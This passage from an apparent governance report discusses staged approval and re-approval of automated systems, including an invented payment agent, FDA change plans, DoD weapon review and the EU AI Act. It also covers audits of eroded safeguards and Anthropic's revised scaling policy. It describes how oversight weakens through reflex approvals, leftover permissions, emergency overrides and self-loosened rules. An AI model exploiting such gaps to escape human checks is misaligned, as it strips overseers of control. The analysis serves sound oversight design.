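Harsh penalties may lead people to hide failures, an effect that a simulation leaves out. A payments manager who knows that the office will lose two hours a day after one report has a reason to describe a wrong payee as a clerical mix-up. Doctronic must report complaints and harmful outcomes to Utah's AI office, which considers the tool to be working correctly when it hands a case to a physician. Likewise, the invented office should never count an invoice against the agent if the agent flagged it and passed it to a clerk. Someone other than the payments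 manager should decide what counts as an error.

### The cost of going slowly

If a system is safer than the people it would replace, delaying it leads to avoidable injuries. Fortune reports that Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that figure held in a new city, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent about 82 of every 100 injury crashes, and each year of delay would let those crashes happen. Waymo has an interest in the result, but its record is far larger than any a pilot could produce.

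A self-driving car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be worse than they are at recognising a closed freeway, and every car running the same program may make the same mistake. Waymo's crash record therefore strongly supports letting it into more cities with similar streets, but it gives much less reason to ignore what happened at the construction site.

The harm from delay also depends on whether people get the benefit while they wait. Doctronic argues in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors, and that missed medication does serious harm. But patients in the first stage still get their renewals, although keeping a physician in the loop for another month takes up physicians' time and limits how many patients the service can take. By contrast, if driverless cars must stay out of a city, nobody there gets a ride in one.

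The invented office can judge how much caution is reasonable by comparing the agent with its clerks. Suppose the clerks make an error in one payment out of every 200, or 0.5%. The agent needs only about 600 error-free payments to show that it is probably no worse, so stage 1 uses that target. The 3,000 payments in stage 2 set a higher standard than the office has ever asked of its staff, and checking them takes about 100 hours of a clerk's time. That much work seems reasonable before letting a program pay bills that nobody checks first, but it would be hard to justify for a program that only sorts the mail.

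The office could also gather evidence faster, without granting the agent more authority, by having it process last year's invoices and comparing its results with the known right answers. This could be done in an afternoon. Old invoices can't show how the agent would cope with a supplier who has learned to deceive it, so this test should shorten stage 1 but not replace it.

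## Deciding when a changed system needs fresh approval

Approval is based on evidence about a particular system, but few systems stay the same for long. Developers replace the model inside an agent, suppliers upgrade the software it uses, and staff find new jobs for it. Any of these changes can lead the agent to do more on its own, even if nobody has changed its permissions.

Suppose the hypothetical accounts office has kept strictly to the page that the finance director and the treasurer signed in March. Under it, the agent may pay invoices under $1,000 from the operating account to parties on the payee list. Each change in the table would leave every word of that page correct.

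| What changes (invented case) | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer replaces the model behind the agent | The agent may read unusual invoices differently |
| Data | The city merges its payee lists, so 300 payees become 2,000 | The agent can pay 1,700 more parties |
| Tools | The bank's payment screen starts sending money instantly | A clerk can no longer recall a mistaken payment |
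| Use | Clerks add employees to the list so that the agent can repay travel costs | The agent pays claims that have no purchase order |
| Surroundings | Fraudsters learn which wording gets a false invoice through | The same agent makes more mistakes |

The first row is the hardest for an office to notice. In 2023, the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, both sold under that name. The March version correctly distinguished prime numbers from composite ones 84% of the time. The June version did so only 51% of the time, partly because it followed instructions to reason step by step less often. A customer who relied on GPT-4 for this task would have received worse answers without changing any settings.

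### A procedure for judging a change

For any change, the office can ask what is different, whether the evidence behind the approval still applies, and how much the agent now differs from its authorised baseline.

Nobody can tell what has changed if the baseline describes only permissions. The March page should also have named the model version, the agent's instructions, its tools, its data sources and the jobs it was meant to do. If the developer can replace the model without notice, the office needs a contract that requires notice, or a service that keeps the old version running until the office agrees to switch.

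The evidence may still apply after some changes but not others. If the model changes, the clean record of 600 payments applies only to the old model, but the office can test the new one on 600 old invoices in an afternoon. If the payee list grows, the evidence about reading invoices still holds, but it doesn't cover the 1,700 new payees. Instant payment makes each error more expensive without changing the error rate, and the director and treasurer may have accepted that rate only because a clerk could recall a payment.

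To measure how far the agent has changed since March, the office could store its March decisions on 1,000 test invoices and compare every later version's decisions with them. Suppose each of five updates changes the agent's decisions on ten invoices. Each update is only a 1% change, but the fifth version could differ from the March version on as many as 50 invoices. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss this total, the same flaw that let a series of 20% rises multiply the payment limit almost ninefold. Some of the 50 differences will be improvements, and a clerk could read them all in under two hours.

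The answers lead to one of three responses. If the evidence still applies and the total distance is small, the office records the change and carries on. If the change weakens the evidence but the agent's job is the same, the office repeats the tests before carrying on. The director and the treasurer must approve again if the agent gains a new kind of payee, payment or use, or if more than, say, 3% of its test decisions differ from those in March. The payments manager shouldn't decide which response applies, because whoever wants a change has a reason to call it minor.

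### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to develop a similar procedure for medical devices. The maker of an FDA-cleared device normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly alters the intended use. A company that retrains its AI program every few months could need a new submission each time.

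A predetermined change control plan can avoid this. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it covers all three main routes to market.

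Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The table applies each part to an imagined program that finds fractures on X-rays.

| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | Specific changes it expects to make | Retrain on more images, and accept images from a second brand of scanner |
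| Protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks | Find at least 95% of fractures in 2,000 X-rays kept out of training |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Retraining could improve results for adults and worsen them for children |

The maker follows the protocol when it later retrains the program. If the new version passes, the maker can release it and record the change in its own files, without another submission. If it fails, the plan doesn't permit its release. A change outside the plan, or a different way of testing a planned change, falls under the ordinary rules and will often need a new submission. The same is usually true of a change to the plan itself. The guidance advises makers to limit the plan to a small number of specific changes that they can test and that keep the device within its intended use, so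 "improve the algorithm as needed" would be too vague.

Caption Guidance, software that coaches someone through taking ultrasound images of the heart, was an early product with such a plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later singled it out for its plan. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and in 98.8% of them the images were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. A plan can cover better coaching for the same images. Interpreting them is a different task, and the company's program for estimating how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat went through a separate clearance.

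A change control plan is a scope approval, since it gives the maker standing permission to alter the device. The FDA's reviewers judge each change before anyone has built it, and the maker later tests the change and decides whether it passes. The arrangement is therefore only as reliable as the pass criteria and the test data. Its main advantage is that the maker sets the criteria before it has an update it is eager to release.

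The invented office could write a plan for model updates. A new version might go live without fresh signatures if it sends no test payment to the wrong party, gets at least as many amounts right as the March version, and uses no new tools. The plan would not cover instant payments or travel claims, which would go to the director and the treasurer.

### Drift through successive device clearances

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety or effectiveness. Once cleared, the new device can serve as the predicate for a later one.

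Even if each device in a chain is equivalent to the one before it, the last may not be equivalent to the first. If the original device has ten important features and each new device replaces two of them, every device shares 80% of its features with the one before it, but the fifth successor may share none with the original.

Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, in an article for *The Lancet Digital Health* (2023). More than a third of the devices descended from a first-generation predicate that contained no AI. In radiology and haematology, some chains led back to 2001 before reaching a predicate with an AI component. The task also often changed along the chains, especially in radiology. A program that marks suspicious spots for a doctor and one that decides whose scan the doctor reads first can fail in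 different ways, even on the same images.

The study shows that the devices have distant ancestors, but not that this caused harm. The researchers found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components, and the FDA usually asks for performance data on the new device and a comparison with the predicate. Drift has done serious damage elsewhere. DePuy withdrew its ASR metal hip implants in 2010, after about one in eight had needed replacement surgery within five years. Researchers later traced one ASR model's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades.

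The FDA does guard against accumulated changes within one product's history. It tells makers to compare a changed device with the version it last cleared, so ten small changes may together require a submission that none would need alone. But each new clearance resets that baseline. The law on change control plans closes one such gap. If a maker has updated a device under its plan, a later applicant may use only the version from before those updates as a predicate. Otherwise, changes that no reviewer had examined in their finished form could become the standard for the next device.

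### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lists the changes after which an autonomous weapon needs fresh approval. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The review governs which weapons the department may develop and field, unlike two-person control of nuclear weapons, which governs the people handling them.

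An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless its intended use falls within an exemption. The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
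- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

For any other autonomous weapon, three officials must approve before formal development begins, and three must approve again before fielding.

| Official | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Must approve | Must approve |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Must approve | Must approve |
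| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Must approve | No vote |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | No vote | Must approve |

Both approvals require all three officials to agree, so one refusal stops the weapon. Before development, the officials check the design and the plans for testing it, and before fielding they check the test results, the operators' training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

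An approved weapon needs both reviews again if there is a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or the countermeasures its users expect from an enemy. All of these except the algorithms can change while the weapon itself stays the same. Suppose the officials approve a drone that hunts radar vehicles in open desert. Sending the same drone into a city would require a new review, and so might an enemy's discovery of how to make a bus resemble a radar vehicle. Adding an autonomous mode to an ordinary weapon also requires review, unless an exemption applies.

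The changed system is compared with the version the officials approved, not the latest one, so a run of small updates should eventually trigger a review. However, the directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". The service that owns the weapon judges first, and a working group of officials advises it on request. Smaller changes still require testing to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features, a useful middle course between a full review and none.

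Little is known about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The public record does not show why. The services may have proposed nothing outside the exemptions, or they may have designed weapons to fit them, in which case the threshold was influencing decisions even though none were escalated.

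### Waiving the review or rewriting it

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials in the table can request a waiver, so one official's request and the Deputy Secretary's decision can replace three approvals. The one-sentence waiver provision doesn't define urgency or set an end date, whereas the Air Force limits temporary departures from its nuclear safety rules to 12 months. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and to limit the use of waivers.

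The directive is also changing. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending on July 24, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, but it was due in early September, so anyone applying the 2023 rules should check whether the department has since replaced them.

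Yearly review could keep the list of triggers up to date as AI improves, but it also gives the department a regular chance to loosen them. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern about a revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgement over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, the former official the Pentagon assigned to update the directive in 2022, is less worried. He told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the military can be trusted to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

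NOTUS reports that a Senate bill would write some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents. The Pentagon could then no longer drop those rules on its own, so Congress would in effect hold a second key to them. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The definition of an autonomous weapon excludes software that draws up a target list for a person to accept, even if the person changes nothing, and the House bill would address that gap.

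### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which also contains the two-person rule for biometric matches, requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a "substantial modification". High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. A change counts if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

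The Act treats planned changes much as the FDA does. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documents do not count as substantial. Retraining a system that ranks job applicants could qualify for this exemption, but using it to choose whom to dismiss would be a new purpose. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties, so a company cannot avoid the test by buying a system and altering it.

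| | FDA change control plan | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that need fresh approval | Usually, significant changes outside the plan | Substantial differences in any of five listed respects | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, or a new purpose |
| Changes approved in advance | Those in the plan that pass its tests | Those within the scope of the earlier approval | Those described in the original assessment |
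| Who first classifies a change | The maker | The service that owns the weapon | The provider, or a customer who alters the system |
| Who gives fresh approval | The FDA | Three senior officials | Usually the provider itself |

The last row shows the largest difference. Providers of most kinds of high-risk system carry out their own assessments, so after a substantial modification they must repeat the assessment, but nobody outside the company gets a chance to refuse the change. Market authorities can investigate later. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly, so a company might put off a worthwhile redesign to stay exempt.

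### Where to set the trigger

Suppose the developer of the invented office's agent releases an update every two weeks, and the director and treasurer take five working days to approve each one. If every update needs their approval, the office spends about half its working days, 130 a year, running a version the developer has already replaced. Some of those updates will fix security flaws. The director and treasurer would also receive 26 nearly identical requests a year, and would probably start signing them without reading them.

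A 3% trigger measured from the previous version would instead lead to too little review. If each update changes 1% of the test decisions, the approvers would review none, and by the end of the year the agent could decide up to 26% of the test invoices differently from the version they approved. If the same trigger were measured from the March baseline, they would review every fourth update, about six a year, provided the differences all accumulated and each approval reset the baseline.

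The FDA usually lets a device maker release a safety fix without a new submission if the fix only strengthens cybersecurity and affects nothing else, or only returns the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared. These conditions are narrow with good reason, because security updates can also cause harm. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company released its main program in stages, but sent this type of update, which described new threats, to everyone at once. Even customers who had chosen to run older versions of the program as a precaution received the faulty update.

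An urgent fix therefore still needs a quick test and, where possible, a small first release. The invented office could test the fix on the 1,000 stored invoices and then on one morning's payments, with a clerk approving each payment. The director and the treasurer would then have ten working days to confirm the fix. If they missed that deadline, the agent would go back to drafting payments until they confirmed it.

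The office can often avoid choosing between a dangerous flaw and a hasty fix by having one key-holder suspend the agent while it decides. Clerks can process 60 invoices a day by hand for a week, though some payments will be late. A naval crew under missile attack can't switch off a faulty defensive weapon so easily, because the ship may have nothing else that reacts fast enough. The case for waiving the review is therefore much stronger in war than in an accounts office. If someone asks to skip the review because suppliers are waiting, the office should usually return the work to the clerks.

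## Finding and repairing safeguards that have weakened

Safeguards on automated authority can weaken without anyone repealing a rule. Clerks may stop reading requests, or a temporary permission may outlast its purpose. An audit finds such changes by comparing what the rules require with what people and software do, and with what they could do. The auditor should neither hold a key nor run the agent, because either role would give the auditor reasons to conclude that all is well.

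| Form of erosion | Sign | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex approval | Very few refusals, each decision taking seconds | Plant fake requests that approvers should refuse | Send fewer requests, or show better evidence with each |
| Keys in few hands | One team runs several key-holders' accounts | Find the smallest group that could approve alone | Move keys to people outside that group |
| Leftover temporary permissions | No end date, or no recent use | Try the permission harmlessly | Revoke it, and put an end date on the next one |
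| Routine emergency overrides | Overrides cluster on busy days | Have somebody else count the real emergencies | Make access expire, and fix the delay people were avoiding |
| Rising thresholds | A shrinking share of decisions reaches a person | Compare the limit with the authorised baseline | Restore the last approved limit until key-holders decide |
| Rules rewritten by those they bind | The rule loosens as its limit comes near | Compare every version with the original | Let somebody else decide on any loosening |

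### Testing approvers with fake requests

A low refusal rate proves little by itself, because most requests may be harmless, as Claude Code's commands usually are. A seeded test is a harmless fake request that approvers should refuse, so the auditor knows the right answer in advance. Cymek describes a similar practice at airports, where checkpoint X-ray machines place fake threat images among the real images. The fake images there are meant to help screeners find real threats, because people who rarely find what they are searching for tend to miss it when it appears.

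Approvers who have recently seen several fake requests probably look harder, so the measured catch rate may hold only while the tests continue. That is a good reason to run the tests permanently instead of once before an inspection.

In the invented accounts office, the payment software would have to recognise each fake invoice by a mark hidden from the clerk, and discard it even if the clerk approved it. Clerks should know that the office runs tests, but not when. The fakes should resemble the invoices the office fears most, such as one from a familiar supplier with new bank details. The auditor should also count how often clerks refuse genuine invoices, since a clerk who refuses anything unusual will score well on the fakes but delay payments to honest suppliers.

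Where two people must approve a request in turn, some of the fake requests used as tests should reach the second person with the first person's approval attached. In a laboratory study that Cymek cites, people checking a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but they did not do so after a less reliable colleague. A test that used only requests without the first approval would not detect this drop in checking.

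Suppose the auditor plants 20 fakes in a quarter, among 600 genuine invoices, and the clerks refuse 18. The clerks' true catch rate may be some way from 90%. The lower end of the 95% range is the rate p at which they would catch 18 or more only 2.5% of the time:

C(20, 18) × p¹⁸(1 − p)² + C(20, 19) × p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025

This gives about 68%. The matching calculation for catching 18 or fewer gives an upper end of about 99%.

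| Fakes refused | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

A fall from 18 to 15 in the next quarter could easily be chance. Planting 100 fakes in a quarter would give a more precise estimate, but one request in seven would then be fake. The auditor could instead combine the results from five quarters of 20 fakes each, but this could hide a recent decline.

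Seeded tests work less well for scope approvals. If the finance director and the treasurer see four real requests a year, a single fake would make up a fifth of the requests they see. An occasional drill may reveal that one of them signs without asking any questions, but it cannot show how often that happens.

Review times help explain a poor score. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends recording who reviewed each request, when the notice went out and when the reviewer answered. It also advises checking these records periodically for signs of fatigue. These two times do not show how long the reviewer spent reading, because a request may sit unopened for an hour before someone approves it in three seconds. The software should also record when the reviewer opened each request.

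### The Ronin theft

In March 2022, thieves took cryptocurrency worth more than $500 million from Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Every withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine keys. In *Back to Building*, its report on the theft, the game's developer, Sky Mavis, explains how the thieves got all five by breaking into one company.

Sky Mavis controlled four of the keys, and Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community, controlled another. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users and asked for help, so Axie DAO gave the company permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attackers later compromised a Sky Mavis employee, used that access to reach the company's four keys, and obtained the fifth signature through the old permission. The FBI attributed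 the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean-backed hacking group.

| Who controlled the nine keys | Organisations a thief had to break into |
|---|---|
| Nine separate organisations | 5 |
| Sky Mavis held four, and others held one each | 2 |
| Sky Mavis held four and could also sign for Axie DAO | 1 |

The written rule was the same in all three rows. Even without the leftover permission, Sky Mavis and any one other key-holder could have met the "five of nine" requirement.

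An auditor can look for the smallest group of people who could meet the approval requirement, counting every key that each person can use, borrow or reset. Suppose one IT administrator in the example office can reset both the finance director's and the treasurer's passwords. That administrator could sign as both of them, so the smallest group is one person. The office could fix this by having different people manage the two accounts.

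Sky Mavis' first notice of the theft, *Community Alert*, confirmed that the signatures on the false withdrawals matched the five keys, so checking signatures would not have exposed the theft. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and did not discover the loss for six days. By comparison, Citibank's routine reconciliation found its Revlon mistake in about fifteen hours.

Sky Mavis quickly raised the number of signatures required from five to eight, according to a copy of its notice on the news site ChainCatcher. That would have stopped thieves with five signatures. But an 8-of-9 rule halts all withdrawals if two keys are unavailable, and it would have let Sky Mavis block any withdrawal by withholding its four signatures. The rule therefore makes more sense as a stopgap than as a permanent rule.

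Sky Mavis then increased the number of keys to 11, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. New keys spread control only if other organisations hold them, because one break-in could reach all the keys Sky Mavis ran on its own systems. The company also planned to require a person's involvement in any withdrawal as large as those in the theft.

### Temporary permissions that remain

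In February 2022, Sky Mavis no longer signed for Axie DAO but still had the ability to do so. An auditor who asked only whether it still signed would have missed this. Auditors should therefore test each supposedly closed route with a harmless request, such as a one-cent payment between two of the office's own accounts, and see whether the software refuses it.

Lack of use is a helpful but imperfect sign that a permission should be revoked. The Ronin arrangement ended in December, 82 to 112 days before the theft, depending on the exact date. A rule that revoked permissions after 90 days without use might have taken effect too late. An end date of December 31 in the original permission would have been safer, because nobody would have had to notice that the work was over.

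The opposite mistake is to revoke a permission that people need only once a year. An agent's permission to send suppliers their annual tax forms will look abandoned by November. Revoking it does little harm if the director and the treasurer can restore it in a day, so the auditor can recommend removing a permission without being certain that it is useless.

AWS advises limiting each standing approval that an office keeps to a specific command, type of input or resource. Higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for standing approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS also warns against "wildcard" approvals, which cover every future operation of a given type. In the invented office, "pay maintenance bills" could cover almost anything a supplier labeled as maintenance. A narrower approval, such as "pay Harlow Plumbing's monthly maintenance bill, up to $400, until June",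 is easy to audit.

### Emergency access that becomes routine

An emergency override lets somebody act without the usual approvals when waiting would do serious harm. Computer administrators call it break-glass access, after the glass that covers a fire alarm. If an office has no override, its staff will probably create one, for example by sharing passwords. But staff may also use an override for ordinary work, because it is the quickest way to get that work done.

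Suppose the invented office gives the payments manager an emergency login that can release a payment without a clerk. The login should close automatically after, say, four hours, because nobody has an urgent reason to remember it once the emergency is over. The software should notify the director and the treasurer as soon as it opens. Reopening it should need another person's agreement, or the manager could keep access permanently by reopening it every four hours. President Eisenhower's advance delegation to military commanders shows how long an emergency power can last without a firm end.

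Changes made through the emergency login remain after it is closed. If the manager added a supplier during those four hours, that supplier stays on the payee list. Any such change should therefore lapse unless the people who normally approve it do so within a few days.

Someone who did not use the access, and does not report to the person who did, should review each use within two working days. In the invented office, this could be the treasurer. A manager who has just rescued a late payment may sincerely believe there was no other choice, and a dishonest manager could describe a theft as a rescue. The treasurer should start from the software's record and check whether waiting would have done harm and whether the manager did anything the emergency did not require.

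If most uses of an emergency override are not emergencies, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow. AWS recommends passing a request to a second reviewer when the first does not answer in time, and normally blocking the operation if nobody answers. A reliable second reviewer removes the most common excuse for an override. Disciplining managers for overrides without providing a second reviewer may only lead them to stop recording their shortcuts.

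### Thresholds that rise

An auditor can often detect a rising limit without reading the settings. If 25 of the hypothetical office's 60 daily invoices reached a clerk in spring but only 10 do in autumn, and the invoices are similar, somebody has probably raised the limit. The auditor can then list every value since the authorised baseline, with its date, reason and signatures. Inflation usually justifies only a small increase. A 3% rise in prices would justify raising a $1,000 limit to $1,030, but not to $5,000.

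Rewording a rule can also raise its threshold without changing any figure, so the auditor needs to compare the words as well as the numbers. Suppose a rule sends "any new payee" to a clerk, and somebody changes it to "any new payee without a tax number". A fraudster with a registered shell company now avoids the clerk.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a commitment to pause development under certain conditions. The policy, first published in September 2023, linked levels of AI capability to the safeguards each level required. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version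 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly. Some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

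Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would become less able to do safety research.

Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any organisation that decides when its own rule applies has this problem. Anthropic dealt with it by making the consequences milder. It could instead have let an outside body make the declaration, but it maintained that no well-established organisations existed for broader outside review.

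The critics mainly object that a pause would have been a credible warning because it would have required a large sacrifice from Anthropic. Williams and Freund expect much less reaction to a report that admits unacceptable risk while defending a model's release. They also fear that other companies will loosen their commitments without adding Anthropic's new reporting. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

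Williams and Freund still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

An auditor who compared every version with the original would find that the loosening began before 2026. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third removed the wording that implied a pause. No outside body had the power to refuse any of these changes, though competition may justify each one.

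The third version also removed the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research. The removed threshold applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and it required the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Under the July policy, the remaining threshold applies if models could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, a ninefold gain that would become 81-fold at twice the pace. Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to stronger monitoring and to outside review of its risk reports, but not to a pause.

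By November 2026, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that it had and quoted a filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, but was giving a personal view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

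### The 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a small, experimental limit on its own research. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considered pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely.

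Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this commitment and calls it hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. Häggström assumes six generations of models for the sake of argument, over which the waits would add up to 84 days. Researchers could also keep using older models during those waits.

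The wait is easier to audit than the old commitment. An auditor can check records to see when training ended and which model the researchers used, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a risk is acceptable. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier, what counts as capabilities research and when the experiment ends. The limit would be much stronger if ending the experiment required the agreement of somebody outside the company.

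### Outside evaluators' powers to publish and to object

An outsider with access to the evidence can check a company's account of its own rules. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic wants such evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks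 the removal was justified.

Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the missing evidence, but readers could not check most of the basis for those conclusions. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies. METR noted some exceptions but reported that the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

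METR can object in public, but it cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before Anthropic announced its terms, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave. Gyges also argues that the ties between METR's staff and AI companies would disqualify an accountant from doing a financial audit. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees. Unlike METR, California's vehicle regulator can suspend a driverless car company's permit without the company's consent.

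Publishing an objection can still influence investors, customers and lawmakers, and it works best before the change takes effect. An organisation that will not give an outside evaluator a veto could announce any loosening of its rules a month ahead and publish the evaluator's opinion with the announcement. The invented office can go further because the city council oversees it. The director and the treasurer could tighten the two-signature rule immediately, but only the council could relax it.

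### An audit of the invented office

Suppose the city's internal auditor examines the accounts office in January, a year after the agent arrived. The payments manager's three changes to the agent's authority are still in force, and the manager also has an emergency login with no time limit. The auditor compares the last quarter of the year with March to May, when the agent's authority still matched the page that the director and the treasurer signed.

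| Measure (invented case) | March–May | October–December |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices that reached a clerk | 1,500 of 3,600 | 600 of 3,600 |
| Refusals among invoices of $5,000 or more | 18 of 600 | 3 of 600 |
| Typical time from opening a request to deciding | 110 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Fake invoices refused | Not tested | 8 of 20 |
| Emergency overrides | 2 | 26 |
| Permissions unused for 60 days | None of 6 | 5 of 14 |
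| Stored test invoices decided differently from March | None | 41 of 1,000 |

The most urgent finding, which the table omits, is that the payments manager can still change the agent's settings alone, and so could undo every other repair. The auditor asks for software that rejects any change unless both the director and the treasurer have approved it. A written rule would not be enough, as Amazon learned when its engineers skipped a second approval.

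The clerks have clearly become less careful, because they caught only eight of the 20 fakes. The fall in refusals alone would not have shown this, since the invoices might have improved. If the clerks catch about 40% of bad invoices and caught three real ones, there were probably seven or eight in all, and four or five got through. Because 20 fakes is a small sample, the number missed could be anywhere from about two to 13. Both estimates assume that the fakes were as hard to spot as the real errors.

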